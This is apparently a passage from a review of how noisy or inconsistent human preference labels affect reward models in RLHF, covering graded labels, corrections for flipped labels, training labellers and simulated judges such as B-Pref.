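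People can instead state how strong their preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on graded labels, with varying shares of them made random. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. Systematically shifting the grades made almost no difference, which is reassuring because people differ in how readily they say "much better".

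*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks which of two preferences is stronger instead of rating their strength on a scale. When the researchers reversed half of these answers, which removes all the information in them, the trained model's accuracy on plain comparisons hardly changed, and in one version it rose slightly. This accuracy is evidently a poor test of whether a model has learned how strong preferences are.

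### Fitting the person to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the preference model, whereas the remedies so far adapt the statistics to people. They tested three interventions: displaying the reward or regret of each clip, training people to calculate it, and changing the wording of the question. Changing the wording took the least effort but had the weakest effect, which was significant only for some models in some settings. Displaying the numbers served as a proof of concept, since a developer who knew the reward would not need to ask people for their preferences.

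Such training may change the preferences that the labels are supposed to measure. This could do little harm in the delivery game, because the researchers had fixed the reward and taught it to everyone, but a chatbot's reply to a grieving user has no fixed reward. If a developer trains labellers to judge such replies by accuracy alone, their labels will probably become more consistent, but the reward model will learn the developer's rule and miss whatever else the labellers cared about. A developer could test for this by asking untrained users whether they agree with the trained labellers' choices.

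### When the assumed human is slightly wrong

No correction will match real people exactly, so it matters how much small errors in the human model affect the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny worst-case error in the human model can make the learned reward arbitrarily wrong. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

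The corrected loss underestimates differences when the developer assumes too few flipped labels and overestimates them when the developer assumes too many. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped. A developer who assumes 5% gets differences of 0.87 for A over B and 1.65 for A over C, below the true values of 1 and 2. A developer who assumes 20% gets 1.44 for A over B. For A over C, the correction implies that people prefer A with a probability of 1.01, which is impossible, and training would push the difference up without limit. Assuming too few flips is therefore safer than assuming too many. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by how well the model predicts held-out labels, but those labels contain the same errors.

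### Simulated judges

Most of this evidence comes from labels that a program produced or altered. Researchers need such labels because they can't count errors without knowing the right answers. But a simulated judge can make a method look better than it is if the judge's errors are the kind the method was built to remove.

Gao and colleagues discarded the pairs with the smallest reward differences and trained on the rest. This helped consistently when the simulated errors fell mainly on close pairs, even after they had removed more than half the data. It didn't help at all when the errors were spread evenly, so a researcher who tested only one kind of noise could have reported either result. The filter also measured closeness with the same reward model that had defined the right answers, and no developer has such a model.

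Lee, Smith and colleagues designed B-Pref, a robotics benchmark published in 2021, to make such tests harder. According to Gao and colleagues, it has five kinds of simulated judge. One follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and another reverses correct answers at a fixed rate. A third judges only by the last part of what it sees, a fourth declines to choose between two poor options, and a fifth calls similar options a tie.

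Gao and colleagues considered some of these unrealistic for text and used three other kinds of noise instead. All three did similar harm at equal error rates, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of them favoured long, confident or agreeable answers, so the conclusion doesn't cover the errors that are hardest to correct. The judge who looks only at the last part comes closer to those errors, and may not be so unrealistic for a tired person who skips to the end of a long answer.

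Human labels can also be partly simulated. Xu and colleagues measured their savings against human labels, but they had first reversed some of those labels to agree with a reward model. This probably removed real mistakes along with some of the inconsistency that is hardest for a reward model to predict.
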